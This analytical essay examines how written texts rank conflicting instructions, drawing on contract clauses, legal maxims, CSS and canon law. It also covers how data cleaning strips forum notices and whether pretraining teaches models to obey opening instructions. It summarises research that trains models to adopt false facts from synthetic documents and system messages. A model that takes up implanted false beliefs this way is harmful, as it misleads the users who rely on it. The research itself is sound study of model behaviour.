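| Interviewer's instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Intended to, but the interview is usually missing |

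## When two written instructions conflict, which one do documents say wins?

People who write contracts, laws and software often state which instruction takes priority, because they can't rely on readers to work it out by common sense. Survey designers usually don't need to, since an interviewer will understand that the designers outrank the respondent.

### A ranking in a government contract

A contract with the US government has many parts, and they sometimes contradict each other. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Order of Precedence-Uniform Contract Format* (1997) is a standard clause for settling such contradictions. It ranks the parts of the contract from highest to lowest:

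1. The Schedule, excluding the specifications
2. Representations and other instructions
3. Contract clauses
4. Other documents, exhibits and attachments
5. The specifications

Suppose an agency orders office chairs. The Schedule, which covers terms such as prices and delivery dates, requires delivery within 30 days. The specifications, which describe the chairs, require 45 days of fabric testing before any chair leaves the factory. The supplier can't do both. The Schedule ranks first and the specifications fifth, so the supplier has to deliver within 30 days. If the specifications also call for four wheels and an attached drawing shows five, the drawing wins, because attachments rank fourth.

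The position of text in this contract is a poor guide to its rank. The specifications are normally part of the Schedule, but the clause ranks them separately, in last place, so neighbouring pages can have the highest and lowest ranks in the contract. Other contracts may use a different order. A model trained on many such contracts could learn to look for a ranking clause, but it would not learn that the opening text wins.

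The clause also ranks parts of one agreement rather than people. In the example, the agency wrote both the delivery date and the testing rule, and nobody later asks the supplier for something else.

### Three maxims that can disagree

Lawyers have three traditional maxims for conflicts between rules, which Relac (2025), in *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?*, sets out under their Latin names. *Lex superior* means that the higher rule beats the lower, *lex posterior* that the later beats the earlier, and *lex specialis* that the specific beats the general. They can give three different answers to the same question, as with these invented rules about fines for late library books:

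| Issued by | Year | Applies to | Fine per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| City council | 2010 | All borrowers | $1.00 |
| Head librarian | 2015 | Students | $0.50 |
| Head librarian | 2022 | All borrowers | $2.00 |

A student returns a book one day late. She owes $1.00 under the first maxim, because the council outranks the librarian. She owes $2.00 under the second, because that rule is the latest, and $0.50 under the third, because only that rule is specifically about students.

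The higher-ranking rule normally wins. A later statute does not override an earlier constitution, as Relac points out, so the student probably owes the council's dollar. Without the council's rule, the choice would be between an earlier specific rule and a later general one, and legal systems differ on which wins. The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), a set of conclusions by a United Nations study group, leaves that choice to the context. Under canon 20 of the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, which governs the Catholic Church, a later universal law doesn't displace an earlier special one unless it expressly says so. By that rule, the student would owe 50 cents.

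The same three maxims conflict when an airline bans discussion of the weather and a passenger asks about snow in Denver. The airline's instruction has the higher rank, but the passenger's question is later and more specific. Two of the three maxims therefore favour the passenger, and a model would side with the airline only if it recognised the difference in rank and gave it priority over the other two.

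International law has a well-known ranking like the airline's. Under Article 103 of the United Nations Charter, a member state's obligations under the Charter prevail over its obligations under any other international agreement, whatever that agreement's date. According to the International Law Commission, the other rule stops applying only where it conflicts with the Charter, much as a passenger's other requests still count after the chatbot declines to discuss the weather.

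In treaty law, the maxim that later rules win works best when the same states signed both treaties. If a state makes incompatible promises to two different partners, it owes each of them what it promised, and the International Law Commission found no general rule for which promise it should keep. Here, as in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a later instruction automatically wins only if it comes from someone entitled to replace the earlier one.

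When two rules contradict each other, logic doesn't seem to me to require that the later one win, because letting the earlier one win would remove the contradiction just as well. Relac gives this argument, which is the standard reply to some legal theorists who have treated "later wins" as a matter of logic. The Austrian philosopher Hans Kelsen did so early in his career, arguing that two contradictory rules can't both be valid in one system.

 

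"Later wins" is a convention, so a model has to learn it from texts that follow it. A newer argument for the rule is that an authority able to change the rules must be able to override its old ones, but the authority could do that by repealing them explicitly.

### Where the latest or most specific instruction wins

Texts in which a later instruction replaces an earlier one are common. An erratum tells readers to replace "north" with "south" on page 40. On the bicycle forum, Priya might recommend the shorter pads, then add to her reply, "EDIT: ignore the above, the 2014 model takes the longer pads." Anyone reading the thread would follow the edit.

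Official amendments work the same way. *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, an article from the law firm Schwabe, describes how the US government first issued interim texts to replace each part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation and is now turning them into permanent rules. One interim document, the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15*, puts an attached set of procedures into force "in lieu of" the text on a department web page. A crawler could save both versions, and someone who found only the older page might not know that it no longer applied.

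In games, the specific instruction often beats the general one. The rules of the card game Magic: The Gathering normally let a player play one land card per turn, but some cards allow another, and when a card contradicts the rulebook, the card wins. The rulebook is the game's closest equivalent to a system message, and much of the fun comes from cards that override it. However, if one effect allows something and another prohibits it, the prohibition wins.

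Style sheets, which tell a web browser how to display a page, combine all three maxims in a fixed order. Under the W3C standard *CSS Cascading and Inheritance Level 3*, a browser first compares where two conflicting declarations come from and whether their writers marked them as important. If those tie, the more specific declaration wins, and if they are equally specific, the last one wins. So a line that turns headings green overrides an earlier line that turned them blue only if the two tie on origin, importance and specificity.

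The first step in resolving conflicting CSS declarations closely resembles the arrangement between operators and users. The website author's declarations normally override the reader's, which override the browser's defaults. But if the author and reader both mark a declaration as important, the reader's wins, so someone who needs large type can have it whatever the author prefers. Anthropic likewise gives users some entitlements that operators can't remove.

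Texts in which the first instruction wins because it is first are harder to find. One example is NetBSD's *ssh_config(5)*, the manual page for the settings of a program that logs in to other computers. For each setting, the program normally uses the first value it finds, checking the command line, then the user's own file, then the system-wide file. If an employee's file and the administrator's system-wide file give different port numbers, the program uses the employee's. This order puts the user above the administrator, which is the reverse of what an operator wants.

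Canon law lets the later instruction win in some cases and the earlier one in others. A decree is a decision that a church authority can issue without a request, and when two equally specific decrees conflict, the later one wins. A rescript grants a favour that somebody has requested. Between two equally specific rescripts, the earlier one wins, according to the Vatican, unless the later one expressly mentions it or the holder of the earlier one has failed to use it out of malice or notable negligence. The code doesn't explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that people could otherwise undo each other's favours by requesting new ones. That is also a good reason for an operator's instruction to survive a later request.

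### Describing a ranking and showing it

A text describes precedence if it states which instruction wins. It shows precedence if it contains an instruction, a later request for the opposite from someone else, and the response of whoever has to choose between them. The contract clause only describes precedence. If the factory manager emailed the chair supplier asking for 45 days and the supplier refused, citing the Schedule, the exchange would show precedence, but it would probably stay in the company's files.

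Canon law describes something much like an operator's authority, in rules that cover standing decisions, later requests and officials with limited discretion. If a diocesan bishop refuses somebody a favour, his deputy can't validly grant it without the bishop's consent, even if the person discloses the refusal. An official whose only task is to carry out an act may refuse only if the act is clearly void, another grave reason stands against it or its conditions haven't been met. If the act seems inopportune in the circumstances, he must suspend it and inform the authority who issued it. But the code contains no dialogue between bishop, petitioner and deputy, so a model can learn to recite these rules without ever predicting a refusal.

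The difference matters because a model learns from the words it has to predict. Once it has memorised the five ranks in the federal clause, it can predict them perfectly without applying them to anything. The W3C's standard is more instructive because it prints three declarations from a reader and three from a website's author, followed by a table of the winning values. For indentation, the reader's important setting of 1em beats the author's important setting of 1.5em. For type size, the author's important 12pt beats both the author's own ordinary 24pt and the reader's ordinary 18pt.

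To predict that table, a model has to work out which instruction won. Suppose it has narrowed the indentation to the two values but can't rank them, so it gives each a probability of one half. Its prediction error on the correct value is then log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If it applies the ranking and gives the correct value a probability of 0.99, the error falls to about 0.01 bits. Each such example therefore trains the model to apply the ranking, whereas another copy of the contract clause mostly trains it to remember the clause.

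Even a small amount of this kind of text might affect what a model learns. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained language models on abstract data generated by simple algorithms before training them on ordinary text. Although the abstract data made up only 0.1% to 0.3% of the total, the models then reached the same prediction error with 55% of the usual data on ordinary language, 67% on code and 86% on informal mathematics. So examples that show a procedure can be useful even when they are rare. But Jiang and colleagues put theirs together at the start of training, whereas examples of precedence are scattered through the web, and the experiment didn't compare showing a rule with describing it. It also tested algorithmic skills, which are very different from deciding whom to obey.

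Contracts and treaties repeat phrases such as "shall prevail" and "takes precedence", so a model can learn what an operator means by them. This may help the model follow a ranking written into its input, but it is not evidence that the model already tends to favour the operator when no ranking is stated.

### Which convention does writing favour?

In written texts, "latest wins" seems to be the usual rule when the same person or institution gives both instructions, and "higher wins" when a recognised authority conflicts with a subordinate one. "First wins" is much rarer. These judgements are based on the form of the texts, not on a corpus count. Counting documents wouldn't be enough without also knowing how often each convention appears on the same page as its result.

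On that measure, "latest wins" probably has a large advantage. A customer in a novel orders tea, changes her mind, and gets coffee. Priya corrects her advice about brake pads, and Dana replies that the longer ones fit. Such pages include both instructions and what somebody did about them. When an instruction wins because it ranks higher, the document more often states the rule without recording what anyone did.

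Court judgments are a partial exception, since they often quote both rules and explain which one prevails. In *Slivenko v. Latvia*, the European Court of Human Rights held that Latvia could not use an earlier treaty with Russia to limit the European Convention on Human Rights. But the International Law Commission notes that there is little case law on conflicts between successive treaties. Judges usually rule after the people involved have acted, so a model trained on the judgment learns which rule should have prevailed but doesn't see anyone write a reply that follows it.

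Complaints about customer service come closer. People post angry accounts of clerks who refused a refund because of company policy, which include a request, a refusal and an absent higher authority. These accounts are probably the best evidence in ordinary text that an employee sides with an employer against a customer. But the policy usually appears only when the clerk cites it, after the customer has asked. A model could learn from this how clerks refuse people without learning to treat an instruction at the top of a page as the reason to refuse.

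The cues for the competing conventions are also easier to find than the cues for rank. "EDIT" marks a correction, the order of the sentences shows which came last, and a card names the exact situation it covers. To rank instructions, a reader has to know who wrote each one and what authority the writer has over the performer. An operator can state this, for example by numbering the priorities, but a bare instruction at the top of a page looks much like the general rules that later text often overrides.

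## How much framing text is left after training data are cleaned?

Framing text can teach a model only if it remains after cleaning, and developers delete most of what they crawl. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a widely used dataset made from one month's crawl of the web. Cleaning reduced the English part of that crawl from 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion, about 11% of the original. Cleaning mostly targets text that surrounds a page's main content or recurs from page to page, and a lot of framing text does both.

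### One forum thread, step by step

A crawler might save Dana's thread about squealing brakes along with the rest of the page. A menu at the top reads "Home > Repairs > Brakes", and a sidebar lists the forum's rules. The thread starts with the moderators' pinned notice: "Give the make and year of your bike. Do not link to shops." Dana's question comes next, followed by Priya's answer, the word "removed" where Tom's link used to be, and the moderator's reply that links to shops break rule 2. Under the terms in the footer, anyone using the site accepts its terms of use and privacy policy.

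*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent cleaning pipeline in enough detail to predict roughly what would happen to this page. The software first looks for the main text by scoring each region on how much text it holds, how much of that text consists of links, and how deeply the region is nested in the page. It would probably remove the menu and footer, which are short and full of links, and the sidebar, whose rules are brief and sit apart from the discussion. The pinned notice has a better chance of being kept, since forums usually display it like any other post.

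How much text is left depends heavily on the extraction software. From the same 10,000 archive files, one program extracted 54.6 billion tokens of English and a stricter one extracted 35.5 billion. Small models trained on the stricter program's output did better on standard tests, although that program took seven times as long to run. One developer's training data may therefore include a sidebar that another developer's software removed.

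FLUX then deletes eleven kinds of line. It drops any line with fewer than two words, so the word "removed" is deleted. The pinned notice survives as written, but "NO LINKS TO SHOPS" would not, because FLUX also drops lines that are more than half capitals. A rule that a moderator writes in capitals for emphasis may therefore never reach a model. If these deletions take out more than 5% of a page's words, FLUX discards the whole page. In a trial on 10,000 archive files, discarding whole pages removed 3.0 billion tokens, more than twice as many as deleting lines did.

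The next step removes repeated paragraphs. FLUX splits each paragraph into short overlapping runs of words and deletes the paragraph if more than 80% of them have already appeared. Suppose the moderators have pinned the same notice to 10,000 threads. FLUX keeps the first copy and deletes the other 9,999, while keeping most of the questions and answers below them. People in those threads still name their bikes and avoid linking to shops, but the rule they are following is missing from the text the model trains on. FLUX also deletes the moderator's reply if it is a stock message, as the many removal messages written by bots tend to be.

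Duplicate removal doesn't affect all framing text equally. It can remove a notice repeated across 10,000 threads, but it would keep one that moderators wrote for a single thread, and such local rules are probably the most instructive. Some pipelines compare only whole documents, which would leave the repeated notice in all 10,000 threads.

Finally, the training software packs documents into sequences of fixed length, 2,048 tokens in the FLUX experiments. If Dana's thread has 5,000 tokens and begins at the start of a sequence, it fills two sequences and 904 tokens of a third. Only the first sequence includes the notice, so the model predicts 59% of the thread without having the notice in its context. A sequence of 8,192 tokens would hold the whole thread.

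Packing also puts unrelated documents next to each other. FLUX places a marker between them but lets the model use text from before the marker, so another website's terms of service might be part of the context for Dana's question. A model trained this way presumably learns that text before a marker rarely matters for what follows.

The table gives the likely result for each part of the page, based on the published rules rather than output from the software.

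| Part of the page | Main-text extraction | Line filters | Removal of repeated paragraphs | Packing into 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidebar rules | Probably lost | | | |
| Pinned notice | Probably kept | Kept, unless mostly capitals | Only the first copy kept | In view only for the start of a long thread |
| Question and answers | Kept | Kept | Mostly kept | Kept, in pieces |
| "Removed" | Probably kept | Lost | | |
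| Moderator's reply | Kept | Kept | Lost if it is a stock message | May be separated from the notice |
| Footer | Probably lost | | | |

### From C4's phrase list to models that edit pages

The best-known rule for removing policy notices was used to build C4, as Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning* (2019). They deleted every line containing "terms of use", "privacy policy", "cookie policy", "use cookies", "uses cookies" or "use of cookies". *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists this as a rule for deleting whole documents, but Raffel and colleagues say they removed lines. A rule for whole documents would have deleted Dana's entire thread because of its footer.

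Some of C4's other rules probably remove more framing text. C4 keeps a line only if it has at least five words and ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. "Be civil." is too short, and "Rule 2: no links to shops" has no full stop. C4 also deletes Marta's stage direction if a website prints it in brackets, as in "(Throughout the act, MARTA answers only in questions.)", because the line ends in a bracket. Her longer speeches stay, so the training text shows her answering only in questions but lacks the direction that explains why.

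However, C4 removes duplicates less aggressively than FLUX does. It keeps only one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurs more than once. The bicycle forum's notice has two sentences, and a different question follows it in each thread, so C4 would usually keep it.

C4 also discards any page that contains a word from a list of obscenities, which cut the dataset from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. Like moderators deleting abuse, this filter makes the surviving threads look more civil than the forum was. But it deletes the whole page, including any notice that asked people to be civil.

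Later pipelines have kept many of these rules. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, applies all of C4's rules of thumb except the one about final punctuation. A component of NVIDIA's data-cleaning software, *nemo_curator.stages.text.modifiers.string.c4*, still offers a version of the policy-notice rule. By default, it removes such text at the top or bottom of a document, and standing instructions are usually at the top.

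Models that edit each page are replacing fixed phrase lists. In *UltraX* (2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues train a small language model to write editing commands, such as one that deletes lines 3 to 5. They intend the deletion command for menus, advertisements, copyright notices and leftovers from page templates. Pinned notices aren't on that list, but the model might well delete one that looks like part of a template.

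Another approach is to filter passages by meaning. The software in *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (Akbiyik, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It keeps the passages closest in meaning to the page's title and description as the core of the page, then deletes any other passage that is too far from that core or too close to an unwanted phrase, such as "Terms", "Policy", "Disclaimer", "Comment" or "Reply". On a page titled "Squealing brakes on a 2014 Trek", a notice about linking to shops could easily count as irrelevant. The software did delete a passage warning readers that a post might contain affiliate links, which is a minor example of framing text. The researchers work for an advertising-technology company and built a general text extractor, so the paper shows what the technique can do, but not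 whether or how language model developers have used it.

Developers have little reason to protect notices, because they judge cleaning by how well models trained on the cleaned data do on tests. Gowtham and colleagues use nine tests, which cover areas such as school science, common sense and exam questions. None measures whether a model keeps to a standing instruction when somebody else objects, so a pipeline could delete every moderator's notice on the web without lowering its scores.

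### Deletion rules are not a measure of loss

A list of deletion rules does not show how much framing text developers have lost, because a rule may rarely match anything, an earlier step may already have removed its target, and some of what it matches may not be framing text. FLUX's rule against cookie notices deleted 75 million tokens in the trial, less than 0.1% of the English text. That count is still hard to interpret, because a ten-word notice may apply to a thousand replies.

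Dodge and colleagues argue that you have to examine the text a filter removed to find out what it does. They did this for C4's obscenity list and found that it disproportionately removed text from and about minority groups, an effect that isn't obvious from the list's purpose. They did not examine the text removed by the rule about policy notices.

Plenty of unwanted text also gets through. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) used a language model to label 328,472 lines from FineWeb, which had already been through C4's phrase rule and other filters. The model classed 14% of the lines as low quality, and legal text was common enough among them to form a distinct group. This is unsurprising because C4's rule catches only lines with one of six phrases, and a clause such as "You may not post unlawful material" contains none of them.

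The most useful figure would be the share of rule-governed text that a model predicts with the rule in its context. In Dana's thread, that share is 41% if the notice remains in the data until packing, and zero if FLUX has deleted it as a duplicate. None of these cleaning studies reports this share for a whole dataset, so any claim that cleaning removes or keeps most framing text is a guess.

### Legal pages survive without the threads they govern

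*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a full count of what remains. The researchers cleaned a web crawl down to 200 billion tokens and trained a classifier, WebOrganizer, to sort the pages into 24 formats. Personal blogs were the largest format, with 22.9% of tokens, followed by product pages with 11.5%. They then applied two popular quality filters, which score pages and keep the highest-scoring ones. FineWeb-Edu favours educational pages, and the DCLM filter favours pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI chat model. The table shows the formats most relevant to framing text, as percentages of tokens.

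| Format | Cleaned crawl | After the FineWeb-Edu filter | After the DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Transcripts of speech | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Technical documentation | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Legal notices | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Legal notices here are whole pages of terms of service, privacy policies, disclaimers and licences. Their 0.6% share is about 1.2 billion tokens, which is plenty for a model to learn how such pages read. Quality filters reduce the share, which is 0.21% in the finished FLUX dataset. Cleaning is most likely to remove the single line attached to a thread, such as Dana's footer. It therefore further separates terms from the content they cover, which websites had already done by putting their terms on a separate page.

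Forum pages are common in the cleaned crawl, where the two forum formats make up 9.1% of the text, or about 18 billion tokens. The share of comment sections and discussion forums varies almost threefold depending on the quality filter. But the classifier assigns each page to its most prominent format, so a thread counts as a forum page whether or not its notice survived. The percentages are also approximate, because the classifier agreed with the large model that supplied its training labels on 92% of the pages where that model was confident, and on 81% for the hardest format.

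### Books, code and forum dumps

Books keep more of their framing text than web pages do, because it is usually part of the book. Project Gutenberg, a digital library of mostly older works, adds its own text to the start and end of each file, giving details of the book, its legal status and sometimes comments by the volunteers who transcribed it. People who analyse the books want to remove this added text, but it varies because volunteers often typed or pasted it by hand. *Removing Manually Generated Boilerplate from Electronic Texts* (Kaser and Lemire, 2007) reports that none of the first ten files posted on one day in February 2007 matched the official template.

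The program identifies boilerplate by its repetition. It reads up to 300 substantial lines at each end of every file and calls a line frequent if it occurs more than ten times in the collection. At the start of a file, it cuts everything through the last frequent line before a run of ten infrequent ones. This removes the library's licence, which tells readers what they may do with the file and has no bearing on how the novel continues. An author's preface normally survives because its lines are unique to the book. Stage directions in a play normally survive too.

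The loss of the transcribers' comments is more serious. For example, a comment explaining that underscores mark italics gives a model information about every later page. If the comment sits between frequent lines, the program deletes it along with them but leaves the underscores in the text.

Code and forum archives can also bypass the filters for web pages if developers add them as separate sources. Meta did this for its first Llama models, whose sources included books, the code site GitHub and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*. A code repository can include instructions for contributors along with the code those instructions cover. However, Meta also stripped boilerplate such as headers from code files, and a programmer might write "Do not edit this file by hand" in a header.

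Meta sorted Stack Exchange answers by score so that the best one came right after the question. This is sensible for teaching a model to answer questions, but it loses the order in which people wrote the answers. If a later answer corrects an earlier one, the model may see the correction first. Sorting therefore removes some of the evidence for "latest wins", the convention that competes with operator authority, although corrections that people add to their own posts stay in place.

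### Prompts and chat logs in recent crawls

Newer crawls contain framing text that people wrote for language models, including published system messages, logs of chatbot conversations, and the instruction files that programmers put in code repositories to direct AI coding agents. Such text can have most of the features of an operator's instruction, and in a saved conversation the reply may come right after it.

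Research papers are one source of framing text. Wettig and colleagues, for example, print the instructions they gave a model for sorting web pages, with the labels "System" and "User" beside them. The names of the roles now occur in ordinary documents, even if the special markers of a chat format never do, as Chan and colleagues expect. This example couldn't teach a model which role takes precedence, though, because the user message repeats the system message's instructions instead of contradicting them.

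It is unclear how much framing text remains after cleaning. None of WebOrganizer's 24 formats is for prompts or chat logs, so a published system message would be classified as documentation or another format. Gowtham and colleagues use the same scheme and also give no separate figure for prompts or chat logs, although their dataset comes from crawls made in late 2025. Neither paper counts instruction files for coding agents.

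Quality filters can give training data a chatbot style even when the data contain no chat logs. The DCLM filter selects ordinary web pages that resemble conversations with GPT-4, and FLUX uses the same filter as one of its two tests for keeping a page. A base model trained on the filtered data is therefore trained on web pages selected partly for sounding like an assistant.

Newer base models are poor evidence of what models learn from forum rules and stage directions. If one follows an instruction at the top of its input, it may have learned to do so from moderators' notices or from published prompts. A Qwen base model, for example, already behaves much like a chat model. Base models trained on crawls from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 avoid most of this problem. C4's crawl is from April 2019, but its filters delete many short rules, so a pre-ChatGPT crawl with lighter cleaning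 would be a better test.

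## Can next-word prediction teach a model that opening text governs the rest?

When a notice does survive cleaning, it can influence the model only by making the text below it easier to predict. Pretraining does not reward the model for obeying the notice.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, write out the loss, or prediction error, for text that follows an opening line:

loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, *c*)

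The opening line is *c*, and xᵢ is the *i*-th token after it. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the actual tokens. An ordinary document that opens with a rule fits the same formula, because the rule is the earliest part of the text the model has read.

On the invented language-learning forum, 5% of all replies were in French, but about 94% of replies under the notice "Replies in French only" were. If a model doesn't use the notice, its prediction error on a French reply is log₂(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits, from the choice of language alone. If it does, the error is log₂(1/0.94), or 0.1 bits. Training adjusts the model to reduce such errors, so it strongly favours using the notice.

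The training pressure to use the notice weakens further down the page. Once a reply has begun "Je pense que", the model can tell from those words that the rest will almost certainly be in French, and by the tenth reply it can also infer the language from the previous nine. The notice then adds almost no information. An airline that tells a model not to discuss the weather needs it to comply on the tenth question too, whatever the first nine were like, and next-word prediction gives the model little practice at that.

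### Web addresses as opening lines

Keskar and colleagues used this effect on purpose when they trained CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter language model, on text with short codes added at the start. After "Reviews Rating: 5.0", CTRL writes praise for a product, and after "Reviews Rating: 1.0" it writes a complaint. Web addresses also work as codes. Given an invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, CTRL writes about Bush if the address contains 2007, Obama if it contains 2014, and Trump if it contains 2018.

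In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested whether such headers also make a model better in general. They put the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training, left it out for the last 10%, and scored the model's predictions only on the document's own tokens. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on ten standard tests as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion.

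The finished model also responds to a web address in its input. On a test of common sense, it got 54.7% of the questions right with no address, 60.9% after the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. When Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each test, such as factquizmaster.com, the average score rose slightly, from 56.7% to 57.2%. This is encouraging for the hypothesis, because an operator's instruction is also an opening line that the model has never seen before.

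But the faster training doesn't show that the model understood its headers. When Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with each website's name replaced by a random string, the average score was the same. The strings had no meaning, so they could only show which documents came from the same site. A forum's notice could likewise improve training by marking the forum's pages as a group, without the model learning to apply the notice.

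The kind of header matters too. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared full web addresses, quality scores, and topic and format labels as headers. A model trained with addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. The scores and labels did not speed up training, but putting a matching topic label in the input improved the trained model's answers.

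A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), changed the explanation by testing finer quality scores and topic labels. The original scores had only three values, and the original topic and format labels came from a fixed list of 576 combinations. With an extra digit in the quality scores, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched one trained on 100 billion ordinary tokens, the same result as with addresses. With freely worded topic labels, it took 80 billion. Headers seem to speed up training only when they are specific. If rules work the same way, "Be civil" would teach a model less than a rule that every title must end with a question mark, but none of these experiments used rules.

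Unlike a rule, an address often ends with words from the page's title, so a model can predict part of the text by copying them. *Beyond URLs* attributes the faster fall in training loss to this. Copying would be a bad way to respond to an operator's message such as "Do not discuss current weather conditions", because the chatbot should avoid its most distinctive word, "weather".

Developers have since used headers in training larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting a readable line before each training example that gives its content type, language, domain and source. These lines describe the text but don't give instructions.

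### When headers make a model worse

In the comparison by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, training with addresses improved test scores only when the prompt included five worked examples. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on artificial languages. The researchers built 32 grammars by making five choices, each between two sets of rules, then trained small models on sentences from all of them. For some models, half the training sentences had a header naming some or all of the five choices.

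The researchers then gave each model the start of a sentence without a header and checked whether it could finish the sentence grammatically. After five symbols, the model trained without headers succeeded 81% of the time, and the one trained with full headers never did. After 25 symbols, they succeeded 82% and 83% of the time, and a model whose headers had named three of the five choices reached 88%.

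Without a header, a model has to work out from the text which header would have fitted:

P(continuation | text) = Σ P(continuation | text, header) × P(header | text)

The sum runs over all possible headers. Models trained with headers get good at the first factor because they can often use the header, but they get less practice at the second. A long text makes up for this by revealing the grammar.

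When data cleaning deletes a forum's notice from most of its threads, a model trained on the remaining text has to infer the rule from people's posts. It gets little practice at reading a rule and applying it, which prepares it poorly for an operator, who typically states a rule once and may give no examples of anyone following it.

### Learning which source to trust

To side with an operator, a model has to give one source more weight than another, not just match its text to a header. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary next-token training can produce such a preference.

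Researchers further trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about famous people, with each name replaced by an alias. A typical question asked what "xyz" did, and the answer was "Queen". Other lines in the training data defined the aliases, for example by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition contained one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and definitions with the other always contradicted them.

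The researchers then trained the model on correct definitions of new aliases, without any questions. Some definitions had the reliable tag and others the unreliable one. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. Since the tags were random strings, the model could only have learned the difference from how well each tag had predicted other text. The effect grew as the researchers made the tags more informative, and disappeared when the tags were unrelated to accuracy.

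The difference was small for ordinary questions and larger when the researchers asked directly for the person's name. But on the name question, definitions with a tag the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the bad source. The researchers used only toy data.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) reports a related effect, in which a special token at the start of useful documents helps a model retain facts when seven-eighths of its training data is junk. Both results concern what a model learns during training, whereas an operator writes a message in the input after training to request a certain kind of reply. A model could learn to treat Wikipedia as more reliable than 4chan without learning anything about which of two people to obey.

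Even a very clear header may not control what a model learns from the text below it. In one experiment in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), every training document opened with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Training on the documents still strengthened the false beliefs, and such warnings reduced the effect only for the most outlandish claims. Models easily classified the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy.

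The experiment closest to an operator's situation puts the header in the system message. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, wrote thousands of false facts and trained a chat model on documents that treated them as true, with the relevant fact in the system message before each document. They then tested the model on false facts it had never seen. For example, they told it that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas, and asked it to help with a travel guide to Canada's capital.

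On simple questions, the original model acted on an unseen fact from the prompt without mentioning its source 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. This is good evidence that training on documents that agree with their headers can teach a model a general habit of writing in line with new ones, though the model had already been through post-training and the headers contained facts rather than instructions.

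The habit was weaker when the user objected. In one test, the user questioned the model's answer and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The model kept to the fact more often than the original model did, but less often than models trained on thousands of documents about that one fact. This may be because Sutradhar and Roger had removed any allusion to the true fact from the training documents, so nothing in them contradicted the header. The model still became somewhat harder to dissuade, which suggests that learning to use headers can also raise their precedence slightly, even without examples of a dispute.

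### A million pages and a thousand disputes

Ordinary web text presumably contains some disputes over opening rules, but perhaps not many. In an example with invented figures, a million pages each open with a rule about how to write the rest. On 999,000 of them nobody objects, and 95% of those pages follow the rule. On the other 1,000, someone later asks for the opposite. Of similar pages that don't state the rule, 20% happen to follow it.

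Take a model that ignores the rule and gives compliance a probability of 20%. On an undisputed page, its average error in predicting whether the text will comply is

0.95 × log₂(1/0.20) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.80) ≈ 2.22 bits

A model that uses the rule gives compliance a probability of 95%, and its average error is

0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

The reduction in prediction loss is about 1.9 bits per page, or 1.9 million bits over the 999,000 pages. The data therefore provide a very strong training signal for the framing effect.

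Now compare two models that both use the rule but disagree about disputes. One expects the opening rule to prevail, with 95% confidence, and the other expects the later order to prevail, with the same confidence. Their predictions are identical on every undisputed page, so 99.9% of the data can't favour either. On a disputed page, whichever model backed the winner has an error that is smaller by log₂(0.95/0.05), or about 4.25 bits. If the later order wins a share *w* of the disputes, the model that backs later orders comes out ahead by

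1,000 × (2*w* − 1) × 4.25 bits

A negative result means that the model that backs the opening rule is ahead.

| Disputes won by the later order | Precedence of the opening rule | Framing effect | Which model predicts better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 75.0 points | The one that backs the opening rule, by 3,400 bits |
| 40% | 60% | 75.0 points | The one that backs the opening rule, by 850 bits |
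| 60% | 40% | 74.9 points | The one that backs later orders, by 850 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 74.9 points | The one that backs later orders, by 3,400 bits |

As on the language-learning forum, precedence can change a lot while the framing effect stays nearly the same. Even the largest advantage, 3,400 bits, is less than 0.2% of what a model saves by using the rule at all.

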